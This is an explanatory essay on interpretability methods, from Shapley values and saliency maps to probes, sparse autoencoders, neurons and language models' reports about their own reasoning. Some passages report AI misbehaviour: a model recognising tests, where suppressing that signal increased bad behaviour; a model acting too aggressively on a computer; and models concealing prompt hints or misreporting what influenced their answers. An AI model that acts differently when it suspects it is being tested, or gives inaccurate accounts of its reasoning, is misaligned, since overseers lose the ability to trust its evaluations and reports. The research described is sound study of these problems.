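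Suppose feature A alone yields 6, feature B alone yields 4, and both together yield 8. If A is added first, it adds 6 and B then adds 2. If B is added first, it adds 4 and A then adds 4. Averaging over the two orders gives A a credit of $(6+4)/2 = 5$ and B a credit of $(2+4)/2 = 3$, which add up to 8.

Without A, the output would fall from 8 to 4, which is a smaller loss than A's Shapley value of 5. Without B, it would fall by 2. A and B overlap by 2, since $6+4$ is 2 more than 8, and the output still includes this shared part if only one of them is missing. The Shapley formula splits the shared part equally, which adds 1 to A's 4.

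The number of subsets doubles with every added input and passes a billion at 30 inputs, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. A deeper problem is that most models need a number in every column, so the researcher has to choose how to fill in an unknown input. For the model that reads only Celsius, if the researcher fills in a missing Celsius value from a random patient, the Fahrenheit column gets no credit, which is correct for this model. If the researcher draws the value only from patients with the same Fahrenheit reading, that reading determines the Celsius temperature, and each column gets half the credit. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what a model relies on should prefer the random patient, even though this again produces impossible cases.

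### Gradient saliency

A photograph can have a million pixels, far too many to shuffle one by one. Gradient saliency scores them all in one pass. It uses the same slopes as training, but holds the parameters fixed and measures how the output would change if the input did:

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x;\theta)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The result is a map of the photograph that is bright where a tiny change in a pixel would move the score most. It shows where the model is sensitive, and people have to guess what it is sensitive to. (Morphing, which alters a picture step by step so that the score rises, shows the change itself.)

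A pixel can have a slope of zero and still matter. Suppose a score rises in step with some signal until the signal reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If the signal is 2, a slight change does nothing, yet without the signal the score would be zero. To deal with this, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients. The method starts at a blank baseline $b$, such as a black image, moves to the real input in small steps, and averages the slopes along the way:

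$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives 1, so the signal gets credit for the whole score.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested such maps in the experiment with randomized networks that Kim described. Maps from guided backpropagation, which keeps only the positive signals as it works backwards through the network, barely changed when the team scrambled the parameters, and mostly traced edges in the photograph. Maps from plain gradients did change, so not every method failed.

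Some of the criticism may have been too harsh. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the comparison between trained and random networks had ignored whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, and had included pixels to which integrated gradients gives zero by design. When they corrected both, the maps from the two networks were uncorrelated. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, added that the choice of task can confound the test, because if the object always stands out from its background, maps from even very different networks may rightly look similar. These replies answer the criticism for some methods, but they also show how easily two people can disagree about whether the same maps have changed.

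### What attributions leave open

Attribution methods often give conflicting results for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods on several datasets and found that the results often differed on which features mattered most, in what order, and even whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had met such conflicts at work, and many resolved them by arbitrary rules, such as trusting a favourite method.

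In a reply of sorts, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that many popular methods do the same thing under different settings. Each approximates the model by a simpler one, but over a different neighbourhood of the input and with a different measure of error. Two methods can therefore disagree and both be right. For a model with a single input and the formula

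$$f(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

the output is 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$. Integrated gradients from 0 to 1 gives the input a credit of $+1$. The slope at $x=1$ is $3-4=-1$. The input has raised the output compared with the baseline, but raising it a little further, to 1.1, would lower the output to 0.88.

This example also shows the main idea behind the theorems in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024). The theorems cover attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its credits add up to the difference between the output and a baseline. It is linear if its credits for the sum of two models equal the sum of its credits for each.

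The simpler model $g(x)=x$ also goes from 0 to 1, so any complete method must give its only input a credit of $+1$, just as it does for the formula above. The two models can't be told apart by credit alone, although near $x=1$ the output of $g$ rises with the input and the output of the formula above falls. A credit of zero can mislead too. The output of $x-x^2$ is 0 at both ends, so the credit is 0, but the output still changes with the input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem persists with many inputs and for any reasonably flexible class of models, including ordinary neural networks. Such methods can do no better than guessing at how the output responds to changes near a given case.

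The theorems show that, without other knowledge of the model, you can't conclude from a Shapley value that raising the feature would raise the score or that the model ignores the feature. Shapley values can still be correct as a division of the total, and these conclusions would be safe for a model known to be linear. You can also change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues note that once the question is precise, this simple approach can beat many complicated attribution methods. For example, Goodfire could lengthen the DNA fragments in a patient's data and see whether the score rises.

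### Probes

The methods described so far assume that the important features are among the inputs. For a photograph or a strand of DNA they usually aren't, since no single pixel stands for an irregular border. Researchers therefore look at the activations of one of the network's middle layers, which are the list of numbers, $h$, that the layer produces for each case.

A probe is a small model that predicts a known property from these numbers. The usual kind is

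$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The researcher collects cases with and without the property, records $h$ for each, fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and tests the probe on new cases. The large network stays as it is. Kim's team found human chess concepts in AlphaZero in this way. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes an even simpler version, in which the researcher averages the activations over many cases that involve cats, and takes the resulting direction as the cat direction.

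High probe accuracy means that a simple formula can recover the property from the layer, but the probe may have learned the task by itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random label and trained a second probe to predict it. If the second probe also does well, the first one's success is weak evidence about the network, because a probe that can memorise random labels could have memorised the real ones too.

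### Present is not the same as used

Even a perfect probe shows only that information is present. Suppose an X-ray model has two internal units. One measures how cloudy the lung looks and the other records which hospital took the picture, and the output is twice the first unit plus zero times the second. A probe can read the hospital with perfect accuracy, but sending the patient to another hospital would not change the diagnosis. Some of the unused information in a network is left over from the input, and some may have helped with another task during training.

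To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher can remove it and run the rest of the network. This is ablation. If the property lies along a direction $v$ of length 1, the simplest version subtracts that direction:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If removing a direction from a model's internal representations changes its output, the model was using something along that direction. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) removed grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from the representations of the language model BERT and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words, compared with removing random directions. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing that property worsened BERT's predictions.

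Ablation has a problem similar to that of duplicate columns. If a network carries the same signal in two places, removing either one may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses neither. Setting a unit to zero can also put the network in a state that no real case produces, so many researchers instead substitute the unit's average value or its value from another case.

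The effect of partly removing a feature is hard to interpret for a similar reason. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Mythos Preview, a probe indicated that the model recognised between 8 and 17% of the situations as tests. Suppressing that signal modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, which shows that the model was using it. But as Astral Codex Ten points out, nobody knows whether the suppression removed 1% of the model's awareness of being tested or all of it, so the size of the effect may not show how much the model depends on that awareness.

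### Concept vectors

Concept vectors combine a probe with a slope. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced them in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, and one of their examples was whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. The researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and fits a linear probe that separates their activations. The vector $v$ that points from "random" towards "striped" is the concept vector. For each zebra photo, the researcher then computes how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

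$$D(x) = \nabla_h f_{\text{zebra}}(h(x)) \cdot v$$

The final score is the share of zebra photos for which $D$ is positive. If $D$ is positive for 90 photos out of 100, the score is 0.9. To check that the score isn't due to chance, the researcher repeats the procedure with vectors made from random pictures and sees whether the stripes score differs clearly from the scores for those vectors.

A high score means that the zebra output generally rises when the layer's activity becomes more "striped". This is evidence about whether the model uses the feature, which a probe alone can't give. But the score ignores the size of the effect, so a feature that raises the output only slightly on every photo gets a perfect 1. The vector also contains whatever else the example pictures share, so if most of the striped things were outdoors, it may partly represent "outdoors".

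The bigger limitation of probes and concept vectors, for someone hoping to learn from a model, is that a person must supply the examples. These methods can find human concepts in a model, but they can't by themselves find a feature that nobody has thought of.

### Sparse autoencoders

One could instead look at the network's internal units, or neurons, one at a time and see what activates each. Early attempts were discouraging. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, a single neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons. In a toy example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 together represent cat, 1 and 3 represent chair, and 2 and 3 represent bread. With 100 neurons there would be 4,950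 such pairs.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the patterns. It is a second network, trained on the activations of the first, with an encoder, a code and a decoder:

$$z = \max(0,\; W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

The encoder turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$, the code. Each entry of $z$ measures how strongly one learned feature is active. The decoder rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' patterns, which are the columns of $W_d$. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

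$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes using many features at once, so most entries of $z$ end up zero. The patterns in $W_d$ have a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the second term by shrinking the code and enlarging the patterns, without using fewer features. In the toy example, a cat on a chair gives the activations $(1,1,0)+(1,0,1)=(2,1,1)$. All three neurons are active, but the code needs only two nonzero entries, one for cat and one for chair.

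The autoencoder is trained without a list of features to find, so it can find features that have no name. People or language models then look at the cases that activate a feature most and guess what they have in common. A variant called a transcoder learns to reproduce a layer's output from the layer's input, so that it can replace the layer. In *Tracing Feature Circuits* (2026), nuppal replaced parts of the small language model GPT-2 with transcoders, some of which used only about 10 to 20 features for each word or piece of a word.

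These features still have to pass the test of use. Ablating thousands of them one at a time is slow, so researchers usually estimate the effects first, by multiplying how active each feature is by the slope of the output with respect to it:

$$\text{attribution}_k \approx z_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}$$

One backward pass through the network gives all the slopes. A feature with an activity of 2 and a slope of 0.15 gets an estimated contribution of 2 × 0.15 = 0.3. As in saliency, the estimate fails where the slope poorly predicts the effect of larger changes, so researchers should ablate the top features to confirm it.

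Labelling features from examples can hide differences in what they do. Anthropic found two features that both responded to the word "green" in similar contexts and favoured similar output words, yet affected the model's behaviour differently. Even a correct label may suggest the wrong role. Astral Codex Ten reports that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when Claude Mythos Preview behaved too aggressively on a computer, and that blocking them made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been restraining it.

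### How well sparse autoencoders work

The reconstruction is never perfect, and small errors in it can make a model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with the reconstruction usually makes its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who also works on these networks, agreed that this was the better way to measure the loss, but also wanted to judge the features by how well people can explain them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind guessed that the features could still be useful. For comparisons with experts, the missing part may contain exactly the information that the model has and experts lack.

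The features also depend on the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on the same activations of a language model, differing only in their random starting numbers. In one large case, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. Autoencoders trained on networks with random parameters can also produce features that look interpretable, and the usual summary scores often fail to distinguish these from features of a trained network. Anyone who reports a new feature should therefore look for it in several runs and check that it disappears when the network's parameters are randomized.

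Sparse autoencoder features have been disappointing on practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on these features with probes trained directly on activations, across 113 datasets. The sparse features gave no consistent advantage, even under difficult conditions where good features should have helped, such as few training examples or wrong labels. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse features could detect chosen concepts in text and steer a model towards them, and simpler methods did better at both.

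But these tests all use concepts that somebody already knows. If a researcher has labelled examples of what to look for, a probe trained on them is hard to beat. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes this point, and it seems right. People who want to learn from a model need candidates for features they haven't thought of, which they can test by other means. An autoencoder that misses most features, or finds different ones each time, could still suggest a good one.

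### The dispute over neurons

These extra methods are worthwhile only if the neurons themselves are hard to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations built from a language model's own neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. Nick Cammarata, who named microscope AI and now works at Goodfire, goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers, Cammarata included, had misread the main evidence for superposition.

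According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed almost entirely unreadable. After improvements to the network's design that left its size and training data unchanged, Cammarata found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Other neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because they grew from one idea into neighbouring ones. One first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair.

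In early audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's output, positive or negative, so a neuron with two different jobs can have one job at each pole. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on the threshold between weak and strong activity and on what counts as one thing.

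*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Goodfire, tested the idea more carefully on a larger model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the relevant neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of what activates each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its output with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

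*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by Anthropic research fellows, examines how neurons affect a language model's output. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to a running total that later layers read. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at what activates this neuron might see two unrelated topics. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts.

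The 1% figure applies to single occasions, so a neuron could still do different jobs at different times. The figure also depends on the Jacobian lens, the tool that translates a neuron's pattern into words. The lens averages slopes over many positions in many texts to estimate how internal activity affects the words a model will later produce, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions contribute mostly noise.

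Others think "clean" is too strong a word. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's test on 23 open models, keeping the rise in loss fixed at 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share but a much larger number of their neurons at each step. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has a simple description, nobody can follow 286,000 at once. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a middle position, expecting overlapping storage in the running total but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference.

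*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's post little more than a hunch, that Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton's figure contradicts Cammarata's 90% less directly than it seems to, because a person can know what every word in a book means without understanding the argument. Cammarata agrees that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

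Goodfire's and Anthropic's results make it reasonable to look at a model's neurons before training an autoencoder. The neurons need no extra training, don't change from one run to the next, and are part of the model itself. But when Shone and Dunlap (2026) used single neurons to detect harmful text in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break models down completely, largely because it needs results that help with safety soon.

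The evidence for interpretable neurons comes mostly from language and image models, whose inputs people already understand. People can easily see, for example, that "diy" and "do it yourself" mean the same thing. But a biologist who looks at the hundred stretches of DNA that most activate a neuron may see nothing in common, even if the neuron responds to exactly one feature. Someone then has to guess a property that can be measured without the model, such as the length of the fragments, and vary it to see whether the output changes with it.

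## Can a language model be asked which features it uses?

A language model can answer in words, so the simplest way to find out which features it uses is to ask it. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, imagines a model that diagnoses a patient with acid reflux. A doctor who wanted to know why could type a follow-up question instead of running an attribution method or training a probe. (Li's post is dated February 2024 but cites work from late 2025.) The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that asking requires no special tools or access to the model's internals.

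### Three things the answer could describe

Suppose a language model classifies a photographed mole as suspicious and gives its irregular border as the reason. This could be a correct report of what the model used, which a researcher would check by smoothing the border in the picture and seeing whether the model's score drops. It could instead repeat a description in the training text of how dermatologists judge moles, and the check would be to consult a textbook. Or it could state a fact about the world, that irregular borders are more common in cancerous moles, and the check would be to compare many moles with their biopsy results.

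A language model's explanation of a diagnosis can be medically correct but wrong about which features the model used. For example, a model might rely mostly on colour but mention the border because articles on skin cancer do. Language models learn from a vast amount of text in which experts explain their decisions, so they become good at writing the explanation that usually goes with a decision. Ordinary training doesn't compare that explanation with the calculation behind the decision. We should therefore expect a fluent and medically sound answer whether or not the model used the features it names. Nisbett and Wilson thought people do something similar when they report a plausible cause for a judgement.

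This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to learn from a model, because an answer recited from experts' writing can't include features that the model uses but experts have not described. Such answers are also unreliable as descriptions of the world. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026), a paper on using language models to suggest which variables matter in a statistical analysis, warns that the suggested weights change with the wording of the prompt and may not match the truth.

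### Checking the answer against the choices

Testing a language model's account of which features it uses requires a measurement that doesn't depend on that account. Researchers can get one through policy capturing, which has also been used with human experts. They fit feature weights to the model's choices and compare them with the weights given in its account.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) requires a model's report about itself to be faithful, meaning that it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded, meaning that it comes from the process it describes. A model that always claims to care most about price will sometimes be right, but its answer isn't grounded, because it would stay the same if the model's choices changed.

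### Macbeth's condo

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran the most direct test of this kind, on OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 shoppers, each with a familiar name and one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Other decisions concerned loans or holidays. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, and each shopper had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The shopper took the option with the higher score:

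$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $x_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that different units can be compared. Suppose Macbeth's weights are 80 for floor area and −100 for ceiling height, and two condos differ only in these attributes. On a scale from 0 to 1, condo A has 0.9 for area and 0.7 for ceiling height, which gives $72 - 70 = 2$. Condo B has 0.4 and 0.1, which gives $32 - 10 = 22$, so Macbeth chooses B, the smaller condo with the lower ceiling.

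The team fine-tuned both models, which means training them further, on 50 such choices for each shopper. The weights themselves never appeared in the training data. Each model then made 50 new choices per shopper, and the team fitted weights to them with a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \hat{w}_i (a_i-b_i)}}$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two options' values and $\hat{w}_i$ are the fitted weights. These correlated 0.84 with the intended weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned the preferences quite well.

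Next, the team asked each model to imagine making a choice for a shopper and to state only how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The team did this ten times per shopper and averaged the answers. The table shows how well the stated weights correlated with the fitted ones.

| Weights the model had to report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights, guessed by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
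| Fine-tuned weights, before training in reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned weights, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the model already had, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Weights the model already had, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The experiment guards well against guessing. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want a low ceiling as a high one, and no text about condos could reveal which. Fine-tuning might have left some of a model's ordinary preferences in place, which the model could then have guessed by common sense. To test this, the first row gives the original models' guesses, which were nearly useless. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their earlier choices, because each question came in a separate conversation.

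The team trained the models to report weights by showing them the correct ones for half the shoppers, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. A correlation of 0.54 means that the stated weights account for about 29% of the variation in the fitted weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means about 55%. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the best correlation for people is about 0.80.

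The last two rows come from 100 new shoppers who had not appeared in the fine-tuning, so the models had to guess their preferences, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would like. The improvement shows that the training also helped with preferences the team had not put in. But it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense could produce both the choices and the report for these shoppers, and the training may partly have taught the models to turn a sensible guess into numbers.

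Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes, and they could then repeat that description without introspecting. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises the same possibility. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know the weights, as long as the description is accurate. It becomes a problem when nobody can check the description, because a stored description may be out of date.

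### Using a feature without being able to report it

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models, and followed the largest one, with 32 billion parameters, through training. Early on, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. The model's choices therefore reflected the preferences long before its reports did, and nobody had trained it to report them.

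Smaller models never reached that level. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters chose well but ended up with negative scores for their reports, which means they tended to report the weights backwards. The researchers can't explain this.

They did find that when the large model could report accurately, the information about preferences was five or six layers earlier in the network. Perhaps the information has to be available before the layers that put it into words. This fits another result, in which the 14-billion-parameter model reported much more accurately after the team trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers out of 40.

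The team also used attribution to compare the added parameters that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The average similarity was 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for models that didn't, where 1 means the patterns were identical. In principle, this comparison could be used to check reports that can't otherwise be verified. But the two groups' scores overlap, so a low score for one model is only weak evidence that its reports are inaccurate.

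If a language model leaves a feature out of its answer, then, this is poor evidence that it doesn't use it.

### Explanations that leave out the cause

A model's explanations can be incomplete even when nobody has put random preferences into it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models would change an answer because of a hint in the prompt, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, and then write out a chain of reasoning that didn't mention the hint (recounted in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*).

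In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied this test to reasoning models, which write a long text before they answer. The team counted only cases where the hint changed the answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young then tested 12 open models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and training method and model family predicted it better than size did. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the private reasoning texts contained acknowledgements, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. The exact rates are uncertain because different ways of classifying the same texts gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

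A model might have learned not to admit relying on something as odd as a hint, but models also misreport their use of legitimate features. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) had language models choose between options, such as two drugs described by efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and name the attribute that mattered most. Weights fitted to earlier choices predicted about 80% of new ones. The named attribute had the largest fitted contribution in 61% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from naming one of the four at random.

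Newer models also often misidentify the facts that influenced them most. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, among others. Each model read 18 facts about a client, recommended one of 13 financial advisors, and listed the three facts that had influenced it most. The team then changed one fact at a time and counted how often the recommendation changed. The order in which the models listed the three facts had a correlation of only about 0.35 with the facts' measured influence. In about 58% of answers, the model left out a fact that had more influence than one it listed.

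Another measure of a fact's strength is how often it preserved the recommendation when the team hid the other 17 facts. By this measure, more reasoning helped GPT-5.4 pick the right facts. The share of answers that omitted a stronger fact fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% with the most reasoning. More reasoning did not steadily improve the order in which the model ranked the facts.

A model can also overstate what it uses. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares stated and fitted weights in credit decisions. Claude rated an applicant's status as a foreign worker as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the fitted weights showed that the models used such protected attributes less than the lender's past policy did.

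### Explanations that help anyway

An incomplete explanation can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help someone predict what a model will do next. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

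$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For instance, if the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it closes a quarter of the gap to 100%, so the score is 0.25. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The team also tried explanations written by other models that had given the same answers, but these helped less, even when the other model was stronger. This is some of the best evidence that a model's explanations contain more than what it has read about experts, since a stronger model should know at least as much about heart disease.

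But between 5 and 15% of explanations led all the predicting models to wrong predictions. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve into the four men, even though that meant taking active measures.

These results can be consistent, because an explanation can mention enough real influences to improve a prediction and still omit the largest one. People who want to learn from the model can treat its explanation as a source of hypotheses, which they have to test by changing the features.

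### Injected concepts

All these experiments compare a model's reports with its behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, 2025) tried to check reports against the model's internal activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", the researchers recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activations for other words. They then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Nothing in the text mentioned bread, so a correct answer had to come from inside the model.

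At the best injection strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. When the researchers injected a pattern made from text in capital letters, the model reported something related to loudness or shouting. It did so before the pattern had affected its writing, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from what it had written.

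The rest of such an answer may still be invented. In another test, the researchers inserted an out-of-place word into the model's response and asked whether the word was intentional. The model normally said it was an accident. But when they had also injected the word's pattern into the model's earlier activations, it often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it.

Singh and colleagues doubt that the models detect injections specifically. They added trials in which they told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but injected nothing into its activations. Two open models that had seemed to pass Anthropic's test often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was offered as a possible answer, the models couldn't tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. They may only have noticed that something was unusual.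 The researchers couldn't run this test on the version of Claude that Anthropic used.

Even on the favourable reading, a model that notices a strong foreign pattern one time in five is far from being able to list the features behind a diagnosis. The experiment does show that an internal state can sometimes cause a correct report about itself.

### Training models to describe their own activity

If models describe themselves badly by default, researchers can train them to do it better. Li calls this introspective interpretability and sets three requirements: the description must match what the model does, it must change when the behaviour changes, and the model must describe itself better than another model could with the same resources.

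In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what activates an internal feature, to predict what happens when someone replaces part of the model's activity, and to predict whether removing some words from a prompt would change the answer. The correct answers came from existing interpretability methods. After training, Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than Qwen3-8B described them, scoring 76 out of 100 against 70. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative, described them just as well. The advantage seems to depend partly on how similar the two models' internal activity is, and doesn't require a model to be describing itself.

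Training a model to explain itself can change the model, so the explanation may no longer fit. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, avoid this by leaving the model alone. They take a pattern of activity $h$, put it through a small adapter, and insert the result where a word would normally go in a prompt that asks for its meaning. The simplest adapter that works well is

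$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a list of numbers as long as $h$. For an 8-billion-parameter model this comes to 4,097 trained numbers. The training examples are patterns with known descriptions, such as sparse autoencoder features that another language model has already labelled.

To test a description of a feature, the researchers had a model write texts that fit it and checked whether these activated the feature. In a 70-billion-parameter model, about 70% of the texts did, compared with 50% of texts written from the labels used in training. One feature was labeled "The assistant should complete a code snippet", and only 2% of the texts written from that label activated it. Without an adapter, the model confidently described the same feature as a small hill or mound of earth, and none of the texts written from that description activated it. With the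 adapter, the model described it as code that responds to events, and 98 to 100% of the texts activated it.

The method can also find a step the model never writes down. Asked where the author of *The Republic* was born, a model can answer "Athens" without mentioning Plato. The adapter produced the missing name at least once for 91% of 500 such questions, compared with 56% without training. However, the researchers generated descriptions at every layer and every word. Where both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name. The researchers knew which name to look for, but someone searching for an unknown feature would have to find it among all the other descriptions.

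Other groups train a separate model to describe the studied model's internal activity in words, but the describer's own knowledge can get into the description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that this happens often, and that a describer can pass existing tests by reading only the conversation. An answer about moles could therefore come from text the describer has read and have nothing to do with the model under study.

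Li also proposes training a model's behaviour to match its descriptions. This should push models towards mechanisms that people can put into words. That could make them more predictable, but might also remove the unfamiliar features that experts most want to learn about.

### Asking for judgements instead of reasons

Researchers can also get features from a language model without asking it for a list. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), language models compare many pairs of items and give a reason each time, and a statistical model identifies which reasons are associated with which choices. This method recovered the features significantly better than asking a model directly, even when that model was GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort.

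These methods work best when the features already have names. Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the five attributes and asked only for the weights. A model such as Pleiades, which takes in DNA and gives a score, can't answer questions in words. Researchers could train another model to describe its activity, but they would need labelled examples, and there are no labels for features that no biologist has described.

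## How are a model's features compared with the experts' features?

A feature suggested by an attribution method, an autoencoder or a model's own explanation is only a candidate. To find out whether it adds anything to the features experts already use, researchers can compare how well models predict with and without it.

### The performance gap

The comparison has four steps.

1. Train the best possible model that uses only the expert features.
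2. Train an unrestricted model on the raw data, test both models on new cases, and measure the gap between their scores.
3. Find a candidate feature that the unrestricted model seems to use.
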